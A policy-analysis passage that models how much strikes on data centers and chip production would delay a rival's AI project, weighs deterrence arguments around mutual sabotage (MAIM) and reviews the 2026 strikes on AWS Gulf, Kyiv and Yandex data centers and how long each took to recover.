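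### Simulating an attack on compute

The 2026 simulation combines these effects. It starts with a target, such as the amount of "effective compute" needed to train a superintelligence. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The simulation estimates the compute available to the United States and China from a forecast of the world's chip supply and Epoch AI's data on where the chips are. China's share of the world total starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the strike, because the author expects tighter controls on its imports. A separate model estimates how fast algorithms improve with a given amount of compute.

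The simulation then removes some of the chips and measures how much later the country reaches the target. It covers three levels of attack:

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | 50% to 90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip production | Chip production only | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the strike comes late |
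| Medium | Existing compute and chip production, once | A similar peak delay, but strikes remain effective for longer |
| Maximal | The same, followed by 90% of new compute every month | About 7.5 years for an early attack, falling to about six months close to the end of training |

The first result agrees with the recovery calculation. Even after a 90% loss, new chips soon outweigh the ones the attacker destroyed. Stopping chip production has a larger effect because most of a country's future compute has not been built yet. Late in the race, however, the loss of the factories hardly matters because the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs. Striking both the installed chips and the factories makes the defender depend on new chips when fewer are coming.

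An attack might frighten the government into taking over the country's chips and pooling them, which would change these results considerably. If the government gives the leading project 90% of the surviving compute and of all later additions, the delay from a medium strike almost disappears. If the attacker hit only chip production, the same pooling could leave the leading project with more compute than it would have had in peace.

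The author concludes that a government should expect strikes on compute to delay a rival by roughly one to five years, not stop it for good. Even that delay is hard to use because of timing. A strike delays the rival longest when superintelligence is still far off, but a government then has little evidence that the rival's project is dangerous enough to justify a war. By the time the evidence is strong, the same strike delays the rival much less.

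The author also expects the attack to be very large, involving several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons. The author considers a Chinese strike on the United States almost infeasible, because the United States has far more compute to destroy and China is less able to project force overseas.

Several assumptions shorten the estimated delays. The simulation assumes that the defender spends whatever it takes to keep to its original schedule and loses only compute, although a real attack could also kill engineers and damage the power grid. Most importantly, it assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research, so that algorithms improve quickly even on few chips. If that acceleration does not happen, lost hardware matters more and the delays are longer, but the rival is also further from superintelligence, so there is less reason to attack it.

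### Whether a short delay is enough

A delay of three years, or even one, may be all an attacker wants. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two to three months. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a scenario in which the United States is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, and suggests that China might then consider strikes on American data centers. If such a strike delayed the United States by a year without slowing China, China would go from three months behind to nine months ahead.

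The simulation cannot settle this objection because it measures how much time the defender loses, not who wins. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) helps somewhat by modeling a pause in AI development between two powers, one of which might secretly keep going. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. A leader whose data centers have been destroyed is in a similar position to one that has paused, although it will keep doing some research. A one-year delay could therefore be long enough for even a follower with less compute to catch up, while one with equal compute would have more than seven months left to build a lead.

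Whether that lead would be worth a war depends on how long it must be to become decisive, a length that *Agreements Have a Clock* calls the critical window. If the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja expect happens, a lead of a few months might be enough. The Asia Society doubts that a lead ever becomes decisive. It argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors will copy each advance, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. If the Asia Society is right, a year's delay would do some economic and military damage but would not be decisive, and attackers would have much less to gain.

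The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly reassuring. The United States did not use its four-year lead to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb, but a government with a short lead in AI might use it to stop a rival.

### Lost investors and repeated strikes

Private companies pay for most AI data centers, and they might stop if the buildings became targets. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay in opening would cost a typical 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, before any repair costs. Insurers would presumably raise their prices too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unknown even in peacetime whether investment will continue at its recent level.

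The simulation leaves out this effect by assuming that the government replaces any missing money. That is plausible for a government that believes its survival is at stake, but it may not hold. According to the recovery formula, if investors' fears permanently halved the flow of new chips, a country that had lost 90% of its compute would regain its old level in about 13 months, compared with 8 under full funding. Its lag behind its original path would shrink toward nine months but never fall below that.

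Repeated strikes have a much greater effect. If the attacker destroys 90% of the existing chips and then 90% of every new delivery, the defender always has a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have. The lag in chips stays at 30 months while the strikes continue, instead of falling to two months within two years. The maximal scenario in the simulation produces its longest delays for the same reason.

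Even then, the defender's remaining chips keep working and its algorithms keep improving, so in the simulation it still eventually reaches superintelligence. Meanwhile, month after month, the attacker would have to find each new site and get through defenses that the victim has had time to strengthen. A single surprise attack might be over before the victim could respond, but a bombing campaign lasting years would give a nuclear-armed victim many opportunities to respond.

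## The view that fear of retaliation matters more than exposure

A country that can retaliate may not need to hide or armor its data centers. Dams, refineries and embassies are also easy to damage, yet governments rarely attack those of a country they are at peace with, largely because they fear retaliation. If the same fear protects data centers, an attack is not likely just because drones are cheap and data centers cannot move.

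Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, applies this reasoning to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Governments have always had many enemies, but wars between states are rare, especially in the past 80 years. Mueller sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

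### What retaliation adds to the cost of an attack

An attack is worth making only if

pG > c + arH

Here p is the chance that the attack works, G is what success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of carrying it out. The chance that the victim finds out who did it is a, the chance that it then retaliates is r, and the harm from that retaliation is H. Exposed sites raise p and lower c, but they have no effect on the last term. Some invented figures show how much that term can matter:

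| | Missile strike | Covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 80% | 30% |
| Cost of the attack (c) | 5 | 1 |
| Chance that the victim traces it (a) | 100% | 30% |
| Chance of retaliation once traced (r) | 50% | 50% |
| Harm from retaliation (H) | 200 | 60 |
| Net result if success is worth 100 | −25 | +20 |
| Net result if success is worth 200 | +55 | +50 |

If the prize is worth 100 units to the attacker, the missile strike would probably succeed but still isn't worth making. Even if the site were so exposed that the strike was certain to succeed, the attacker would end up 5 units worse off. Covert sabotage is worthwhile because the victim often doesn't know whom to punish. If the victim could always trace it, the attacker would lose 1 unit instead of gaining 20. But if the prize doubles to 200, retaliation no longer deters either attack.

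The gain from an attack includes any disaster the attacker expects to avoid by acting. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose desperate leaders began a ruinous war because they thought the alternative was worse. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same way.

The threat to retaliate also has to be believable. Threatening to destroy the attacker's data centers may not be enough, since a country that is losing the AI race might gladly give up its weak AI sector to cripple a strong one. The victim therefore has to threaten something else the attacker values, and the more drastic the threat, the more the attacker may doubt it. Nuclear weapons partly solve this problem because even a small chance of a nuclear response is frightening. But Mueller is certain that some attacks are too small to provoke one, and nobody knows in advance exactly where the threshold is.

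Crippling the whole American AI sector by force would take far more than a few low-casualty strikes, and an attack that large might provoke a devastating response. A smaller attack would be safer for the attacker but would achieve less.

Mueller mentions that placing likely targets near civilians can make threats of retaliation more believable, because a strike would then probably escalate the conflict. Building data centers far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would weaken that protection. However, the laws of war require governments to keep military targets away from dense populations where feasible.

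### Why critics doubt the threat of sabotage

MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on threats of sabotage, but the owner of an AI project can threaten to retaliate against whoever sabotages it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, consider this the biggest problem with the proposal's credibility. They note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data center would probably be even riskier than a cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than to launch one.

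The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, lists the conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing a red line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor that line and explain it. That state must also be able and willing to act. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival would gain by crossing the line, and the rival must base its decisions on what it stands to gain and lose. MIRI and other critics doubt that MAIM meets most of these conditions.

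#### A visible red line

AI systems improve gradually, without a distinct event like a missile launch. A developer can therefore move toward superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify a war. It may also take a step large enough to justify one by accident, since developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do and often improve it considerably after its main training. A foreign government has to judge these advances from outside.

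In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes American officials could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence, or they might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost relatively little to develop. If each government fears that the other will attack on such evidence, each has a reason to attack first.

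Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, an intelligence recursion (fully automated AI research). In most projections, they write, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would lead to a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Governments could clarify their limits through talks and, if those fail, through mild sabotage.

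The power grid is an imperfect comparison because everyone would know if it went down, even if its owner had been vague about how it would respond. With AI, the rival may not know whether anything has happened. Unhackable software would make this worse by keeping out spies. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that mutual sabotage needs a level of security high enough to keep out terrorists but low enough for governments to watch and disrupt each other's projects. Unhackable software would exceed that level.

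#### The ability to strike

In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that the basic threat in MAIM isn't credible. Mazarr repeats their reasons in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. And if one side reached superintelligence before the other struck, it could probably block the strike.

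MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it. In two sets of war games about advanced AI, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. MIRI's author had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development in a game, but acknowledges that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the games' designers assume about repairs.

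Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop the project. It forces the owner to spend money on protection instead of research, and it gives developers a reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This argument is plausible, but more modest than the claim that states can prevent each other from reaching superintelligence.

#### The will to strike

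Barnett and Scher doubt that leaders would order an attack as drastic as destroying data centers in peacetime. They list several cases in which states sabotaged rivals' weapons projects, including the Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear program and American cyber operations against North Korea's. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and the operations against North Korea were digital.

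Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone reaches superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. The estimate covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, though Delaney considers the severe attacks much less likely. If nobody could hack the software, the chance of a six-month delay would presumably be lower, because China would lose its least risky option.

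Hendrycks and Khoja expect leaders to become more willing to act as they come to understand the stakes. They point out that people in 1930 would have found nuclear deterrence absurd, yet it later became normal. They also regard sabotage as self-defense against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the real aggression. They answer the objection that MAIM could lead to war by saying that any race to superintelligence carries that danger, with or without MAIM. They don't explain why a nuclear-armed country would accept a missile strike without hitting back, even if the attacker called it self-defense. Their escalation ladder offers a partial answer, since a government that starts with mild sabotage can stop if the response is too severe.

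Wildeford and Delaney also object that the victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM works even if sabotage is anonymous, since a developer that expects to lose its project has a reason to halt it, whoever the saboteur is. They are right, and anonymity also makes the threat of sabotage stronger because it protects the saboteur from retaliation.

#### A threat that outweighs the prize

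The prize affects both sides. RAND researchers argued in 2025 that giving up an AI project is about as bad for its owner as losing it to sabotage, so the owner may as well continue. MIRI adds that a delay alone is unlikely to deter a government that hopes to dominate the world or fears that its rival will. Threatening more than the project would strengthen the threat but also make a wider war more likely.

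How much an attacker gains depends on what a rival could do with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that it could overcome nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, the political scientist who wrote the 1997 history of the offense-defense balance, disagrees in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He doubts that even a very capable AI could make a government highly confident of destroying a rival's whole nuclear arsenal at once. The attacker could never test such a strike in reality, and the defender has many ways to hide, move and duplicate its weapons.

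If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion, so it has much less reason to start a war over data centers. Nuclear weapons would then protect data centers because an attacker would gain less and face worse retaliation. But a leader who wrongly believes that superintelligence will end nuclear deterrence could still order an attack, which is why Mueller advises governments that lead in AI not to exaggerate its military power.

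### Hacking and force compared

Attacks differ in how easily the victim can trace them, how easily it can undo the damage, and how likely they are to start a war.

| | Cyberattack | Covert physical sabotage | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the attacker | Often slow and disputed | May take days or years | Usually quick |
| Undoing the damage | Often possible from saved copies | Requires repairs | Requires repairs or a new building |
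| Risk of war | Usually lowest | Depends on the damage and the evidence | Highest |

Physical attacks are usually easier to trace than cyberattacks because they require equipment and people in particular places. Mueller considers it safe to assume that no state could bomb American AI sites anonymously, because American sensors would detect the attack and very few states could carry it out. A cyberattack needs no missile or launch site, and the attacker can copy the habits of another country's hackers. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make such imitation easier. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players acting as senior American officials faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to find out who was responsible.

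Digital damage is also often easier to reverse than physical damage. According to MIRI, developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Some cyberattacks destroy equipment, but even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

Unhackable software would therefore remove the kind of attack that is usually hardest to punish. The remaining attacks would do greater and more lasting damage, but a government would take a larger risk by ordering them. That risk partly offsets the danger that a government without digital options will turn to force, because it might attack less often. Covert physical sabotage is the main exception, because it can cause lasting damage without an obvious culprit.

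### Sabotage that no government admits

In September 2022, explosions wrecked three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea. Many Western politicians and commentators first suspected Russia. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without charging anyone, and German prosecutors came to suspect a group of Ukrainians. In October 2025 a Polish court refused to extradite one suspect to Germany, and in November Italy extradited another, more than three years after the explosions. Ukraine's government has denied involvement.

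The attackers, whoever sent them, destroyed infrastructure worth billions of dollars, and no government openly retaliated during those three years. A government that had retaliated in the first weeks might have hit the wrong country. The case is an imperfect test of whether fear of retaliation deters attacks, because Russia had already cut off most of the gas and the main suspects came from a country that Germany was helping to defend.

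Investigators have worked faster elsewhere. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a Polish railway line used to send aid to Ukraine. Within days, Poland's prime minister named Russian intelligence as the sponsor and said the two suspects had fled to Belarus. Russia denied involvement. Poland closed the last Russian consulate in the country, a mild punishment for an attack that could have killed many people. British courts convicted and imprisoned several men over a 2024 arson attack on a London warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine. One of the men had arranged the attack for Russia's Wagner Group, but the sponsors were beyond the courts' reach.

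Finding the culprit is only part of the difficulty, because even a government that is confident about who ordered an attack may not think a burned warehouse or a damaged track is worth a serious confrontation.

That protection probably would not extend to a saboteur whose campaign was large enough to change the AI race. Mueller notes that attacks subtle enough to conceal may also have limited effects, and each further attack gives investigators another chance. If they had a 20% chance of tracing each act independently, they would have an 89% chance of tracing at least one of ten. The victim would also become more willing to retaliate as the damage grew. Deniable sabotage could delay one site or raise everyone's costs, but a government could hardly expect to stay anonymous while destroying most of a rival's compute.

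Where punishment is unreliable, owners can still make sabotage less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI sector resilient enough to absorb attacks. Mueller cautions that this kind of deterrence may not stop an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying, even when the odds of success are very poor.

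### Rivals at war and rivals at peace

The threat of retaliation did not stop Russia and Ukraine from striking each other's data centers in 2026, when they had been at war for years. Each side was already using missiles and drones against the other, so attacking one more target added little to the retaliation it could expect. Two rivals at peace have much more to lose, because the first strike could start a war.

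The exchange is therefore weak evidence about a peacetime attack, but a useful warning about what might happen once a war has begun for other reasons. Mueller notes that the United States and China might attack each other's AI sectors during a war over Taiwan, to weaken the enemy's economy or put pressure on its government. Delaney also thinks that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish in such a war. Deterrence might protect data centers for decades and then fail when a war breaks out. Even then, nuclear powers would have reasons to limit what they attack in each other's homelands.

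### Promises not to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so neither country should face a single moment when it must strike or lose. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises, and would combine the commitments with good intelligence, continued investment in AI and stronger protection.

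India and Pakistan have had a similar agreement about nuclear facilities since 1991. Each promises not to attack, or help anyone else attack, the other's reactors, enrichment plants and other listed types of installation. They exchange lists of the facilities and their locations every January 1, and did so in 2026, less than a year after fighting each other with missiles and drones. Neither government had reported a strike on a nuclear facility during that conflict. The agreement may have helped, but both countries also had nuclear weapons and reason to avoid spreading radiation across a region they share.

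Data centers are a harder case than nuclear power stations. Destroying one releases no radioactive cloud, so the attacker risks less harm to itself. A nuclear power station also has a fairly clear purpose, while a data center might serve hospitals and an army on the same day. A government at war would be reluctant to spare a building that was helping to direct enemy weapons. Lists of locations would at least reveal little about the largest sites, which are already hard to hide, but a government might leave out the secret ones it most wanted to protect.

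A promise not to attack would be easier to verify than a limit on AI research. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues against signing AI agreements whose violations nobody can detect, because the honest side accepts limits while the cheat gains an advantage. That objection has much less force against a promise not to launch missiles, since the victim would notice at once, but it still applies to covert sabotage. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two countries to limit their talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and not negotiate an arms-control deal, which would leave little room for even a promise not to attack.

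A non-attack agreement would also conflict with MAIM, which depends on each state remaining free to sabotage the other. Barnett and Scher suggest almost the opposite, an agreement to ban data centers that are secret or housed in bunkers or submarines, so that governments could keep watching and threatening each other's projects. If a government feared a rival's AI and could not hack it, it would give up its last direct means of stopping the project by promising not to attack. It would probably want inspections or limits on the research in return, and those are much harder to verify than the absence of missiles.

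## How much damage strikes on data centers have done, and for how long

Three campaigns in 2026 provide evidence of how long data centers take to recover from strikes. Iran hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March and April, Russia struck data centers in Kyiv in September, and Ukraine struck five in Russia in October. The Gulf strikes were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

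Some services came back within about two hours, but some buildings were still out of use after six months, and some data is permanently lost.

| | Gulf, March and April | Kyiv, September | Russia, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites hit | Two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, with further strikes later | Several data centers used by internet and television companies | Three Yandex sites, one Sberbank site and one VKontakte site |
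| Damage | Structural damage, fire, water, loss of power | Damaged equipment and lines, loss of power | Two Yandex sites halted, parts of a third disabled; few details on the others |
| Services lost | Banking, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery | Home internet, television | E-mail, payments, ride-hailing, AI assistants, court databases |
| Time to recover | Overnight for one customer that moved elsewhere; over six months for the sites | About two hours for most customers of one provider | Weeks for most stored files; up to six months forecast for new equipment |
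| Data lost for good | Data held only in one UAE zone or only in Bahrain | None reported | 2.84% of customer data in Yandex Cloud |
| What kept working | Some work in the UAE, and Amazon's other regions | Services with backup sites | Sberbank's services, and some of Yandex's |

### Why losing two zones defeated Amazon's backups

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. It groups its data centers into 39 regions worldwide and divides each region into at least three availability zones. A zone consists of one or more data centers with their own power and network connections, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*. The zones in a region are separated so that a single accident should not disable two of them, but they are within 100 km of each other so that computers can copy each change to another zone within milliseconds. AWS's examples of such accidents include power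 failures, earthquakes, fires and floods, but not war.

Suppose a region's customers need 100 units of computing capacity and each of its three zones has 50. Any two zones can then do all the work, so the region can lose one without its customers noticing much. If it loses two, the last zone can do only half the work. A similar shortage could occur within a single zone. Mike Chapple, an IT professor, told Chan (2026, *Iran’s revenge*) that a zone that lost several data centers might not have enough capacity left for all the work.

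Many storage systems accept a change only after most copies of a record have confirmed it, which keeps the copies consistent. A system with three copies can lose one and keep working, but if it loses two, it may stop accepting changes even though the last copy is intact.

Spreading data centers across separate zones works well against accidents because they rarely happen in two zones at once. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, and the fires were independent, the chance of losing at least two zones that year would be about 0.03%. Adding a 1% annual chance of a war in which the enemy strikes two zones would make losing two more than 30 times as likely. The distance between zones does little to reduce that risk, because an enemy that can reach one zone can usually reach another 50 km away.

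At about 16:30 local time on March 1, objects struck a data center in one of AWS's zones in the UAE and started a fire, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). About 18 hours later, AWS reported that a second zone had lost power. The third zone had connection problems, and many attempts to move data into or out of storage failed, according to The Stack's *Get your data out now, says AWS on ME-CENTRAL-1*. This made it hard for customers to copy their data out during the outage.

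Some of the damage came from putting out the fires. The fire department shut off the power and the backup generators at the first site, and AWS said that firefighting caused water damage at some sites. Water can ruin servers that the explosion did not reach, and engineers have to inspect wet equipment before they can safely switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026) lists flooding and mechanical failures in the cooling systems as well as blast damage. In Bahrain, the first drone disabled a zone by landing near a data center, without hitting it.

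Accounts differ on how far the disruption spread. Chan called it localized and limited compared with earlier software failures at AWS, which had caused outages around the world. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) described widespread regional and global disruption. The effects were severe within the Gulf, where three large banks in the UAE reported outages and the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem went down.

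Chan's comparison also matters for rivals with unhackable software. A software fault can spread to every site that runs the same program, while a bomb damages only the sites it reaches. An attacker limited to force must therefore strike many sites to cause the kind of global outage that a single software fault can cause.

### What Amazon could not restore

AWS's forecasts worsened. In early March it expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). After Iran struck again over the following weeks, AWS said restoring normal operations in the UAE would take several months. Some customers' work there was still running normally, but AWS stopped charging for the region and urged all customers to move their work elsewhere.

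On September 15, six and a half months after the first strike, AWS announced that some data was beyond recovery. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says the lost data was held only at two of the three damaged facilities. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes statements that suggest a larger loss. In the UAE, AWS gave up on recovering data held only in one of the three zones and was still working on the other two. In Bahrain, it gave up on recovering any data held only in that region, because the damage had spread to several zones.

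Customers in the UAE who followed Amazon's usual design and kept copies in all three zones could still hope to recover their data, but customers in Bahrain who did the same lost all of theirs unless they had another copy outside the country.

In Bahrain, the first strike disabled one AWS zone in early March, and the region went completely offline only when a second zone failed in April. Customers had about a month to move. AWS said that most customers in both countries had relocated before the losses became permanent, using backups or other solutions. Careem moved to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*.

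The sites themselves have taken much longer to restore. In September, AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, about nine months after that region went offline. The region may still be offline when that update comes.

These months are not a reliable measure of how long repairs take. Tom's Hardware noted that repairs were risky while fighting could resume, and that a chip shortage could slow them further. In October, Iran's security chief threatened to target data centers and undersea cables if the war restarted. AWS could also serve its customers from dozens of other regions, so it had little reason to rush repairs in a dangerous one. A government that had lost its main AI site would presumably take more risks and pay more to rebuild.

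### Kyiv's outages were shorter

Russian drones damaged data centers and telecommunications equipment in Kyiv on September 23. Around 100,000 households in the city and the surrounding region had internet problems, according to *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026). The provider Utels lost power at a damaged data center that held its core network equipment but restored service to most customers in about two hours. Another provider, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half its network after the attack damaged several of its sites.

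Later that week, on September 25, Russia hit an office building that housed a Datagroup data center. The company said all its services kept running from backup sites. The next day, an attack forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down, which interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

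Datagroup's backup sites probably explain much of the difference, although the Cosmonova building may also have suffered worse damage. Ukrainian companies also had practice, because a strike in July had damaged one of Kyiv's main data centers and both Utels and Pautina had reported damage from earlier attacks. Utels presumably restored its service in two hours by switching to other equipment or another power supply, since that is too little time to repair a badly damaged building.

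Even a short outage can be dangerous during an air raid. Ukraine's foreign minister said people rely on the internet for warnings of incoming missiles and drones. Russia's attacks on Kyiv on September 23 killed two people and injured at least 43. Russia's Defense Ministry said the data centers it struck processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. If the aim was to interrupt that work during other attacks, an outage of a few hours might have been enough.

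Recovery in Kyiv is a poor guide to recovery at an AI data center, because much of the damaged equipment carried internet traffic. A provider can often reroute traffic through ordinary network equipment, but a developer that loses thousands of AI chips has to find thousands of others that are not in use, along with the power and cooling to run them.

### Yandex recovered most of its files within weeks

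Ukrainian drones hit a Yandex data center in Sasovo on October 8, another in Kaluga the next day and a third in Vladimir on October 11. The strikes halted operations at Sasovo and Vladimir and disabled several modules at Kaluga, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Drones then hit a site owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on October 14 and one serving the social network VKontakte on October 18.

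Yandex had made the same kind of assumption as Amazon. It had run drills for an accident that disabled one of its six data centers, but within four days it lost the use of all or part of three, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). The outages disrupted ride-hailing, online shopping, banking, and Yandex's virtual assistant and AI chatbots. Arbitration courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone sessions.

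Users of the company's file storage service, Yandex Disk, could reach 96% of its data by October 28, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 96% данных на «Диске»* (2026). The figure reached 99.55% by November 19, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026), and the service's main functions were working again. By December 2, less than eight weeks after the last strike on Yandex, it was 99.99%, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

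Yandex Cloud, which rents storage and computing to businesses, did worse. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the company recovered 97.16% of customer data there. The company said the other 2.84% could not be restored because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

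The loss was larger than the percentage suggests. Meduza estimates that it could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes and tens of millions of files. Only customers without backups on the platform lost data. Some of them may have lost everything they stored there, though others may have had copies elsewhere.

Yandex Cloud's customers had to switch on backups themselves. Yandex now turns them on automatically for new virtual machines (rented shares of a server that work like separate computers), although customers can still decline, according to Открытые системы's *Yandex Cloud не сможет восстановить около 3% клиентских данных* (2026). Backups cost a customer far less than a spare data center and would have prevented the permanent losses.

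A company can restore access to files much more easily than it can restore computing capacity, because it can copy files to whatever storage it has left. Replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to an industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Companies also expected higher prices for servers and cloud services, partly because the strikes had made computing capacity scarce, so customers of other providers would bear some of the cost. Yandex was uncertain enough about its losses to withdraw its revenue forecast for the year.

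### Yandex's supercomputers survived

In October, most experts predicted that repairs would take months or years. The longest forecasts were for AI chips. Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train its models, were all in data centers that Ukraine struck, two of them at Sasovo. They use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can buy only indirectly and at high cost because of Western sanctions. Martin therefore expected the strikes to set back Russian AI further.

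Yandex later said that the drones had not damaged any of its three supercomputers. By October 26 it had moved them out of the sites and was installing them elsewhere, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). If that is true, Yandex lost some ordinary storage but kept its most specialized machines, which are the hardest to replace.

The claim comes from Yandex, which has customers and investors to reassure. Even if it is accurate, the machines were still being set up 18 days after the first strike, so Yandex had lost at least some training time. But a company with intact chips can get them running in another hall much sooner than it can buy new ones.

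Moving them was also easier than it would be at a leading AI company. A source close to Yandex told Forbes Russia that the three supercomputers work independently and can be housed in different places. They are also fairly old. Their A100 chips are a 2020 model, and Yandex's best machine, Chervonenkis, fell from 19th place in the world ranking in 2021 to 101st by the time of the strikes. The largest American AI sites hold hundreds of thousands of newer chips, and few other places could supply enough electricity for them.

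It is hard to say how far the strikes set back Russian AI. One Russian internet activist told the Associated Press that the strikes put the country far behind in the AI race, but estimates of how far behind it already was differ widely. Sberbank's estimates put the gap with the United States and China at up to nine months, while Martin cites a Russian university's estimate of as much as three to five years. Because the starting point is so uncertain, an outside observer could hardly detect an additional delay of a few months.

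### Which Russian site was the largest?

Reports disagree about the importance of the Sberbank site in Balakovo. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, calls it Russia's biggest data center, while Martin describes it as still under construction. Both can be right, since Russian state media reported in 2024 that the site would host the country's biggest supercomputer, which is due to start work in 2027. Balakovo may therefore lead in size or planned capacity, while the Yandex sites were doing more of Russia's computing in October.

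If the site had not yet taken on much work, customers would have noticed little, which would also help explain why Sberbank reported no disruption. Sberbank's most advanced working supercomputer is in Moscow. A Russian military blogger credited the bank with protecting its data centers better than Yandex does, which may be true.

A strike on an unfinished site can still delay an AI project, because new chips may arrive before the building is ready. Sberbank has not said how badly the drones damaged the site, so it is not yet clear whether its supercomputer will be late.

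### Copies abroad, and laws against them

Many governments require some or all data to stay inside the country, usually to protect privacy or keep it out of foreign hands. Christian explains that because of these rules, some banks, hospitals and public agencies in the Gulf could not legally move their data to a working AWS region abroad. They had to wait for the damaged local sites to recover, while companies such as Careem moved elsewhere.

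Russia has a strict rule of this kind, and Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that it makes the country's data easier to attack. Ukraine stores copies of critical data on servers in allied European countries, which helped limit the damage from Russian strikes. To destroy those copies, an attacker would have to strike a member of the European Union or NATO. Storing data abroad therefore protects it through distance and, to some extent, through the host country's ability to retaliate.

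The Yandex case suggests that storing data abroad is not always necessary, though. All the customer data with backups in Yandex Cloud survived, even though Russian law kept it in the country. Russia is large, and Ukraine struck only three of the company's six data centers. Bahrain's size leaves little room to put sites far apart. Requiring data to stay at home is therefore much riskier in a small country, or in any country whose enemy can reach all of its territory.

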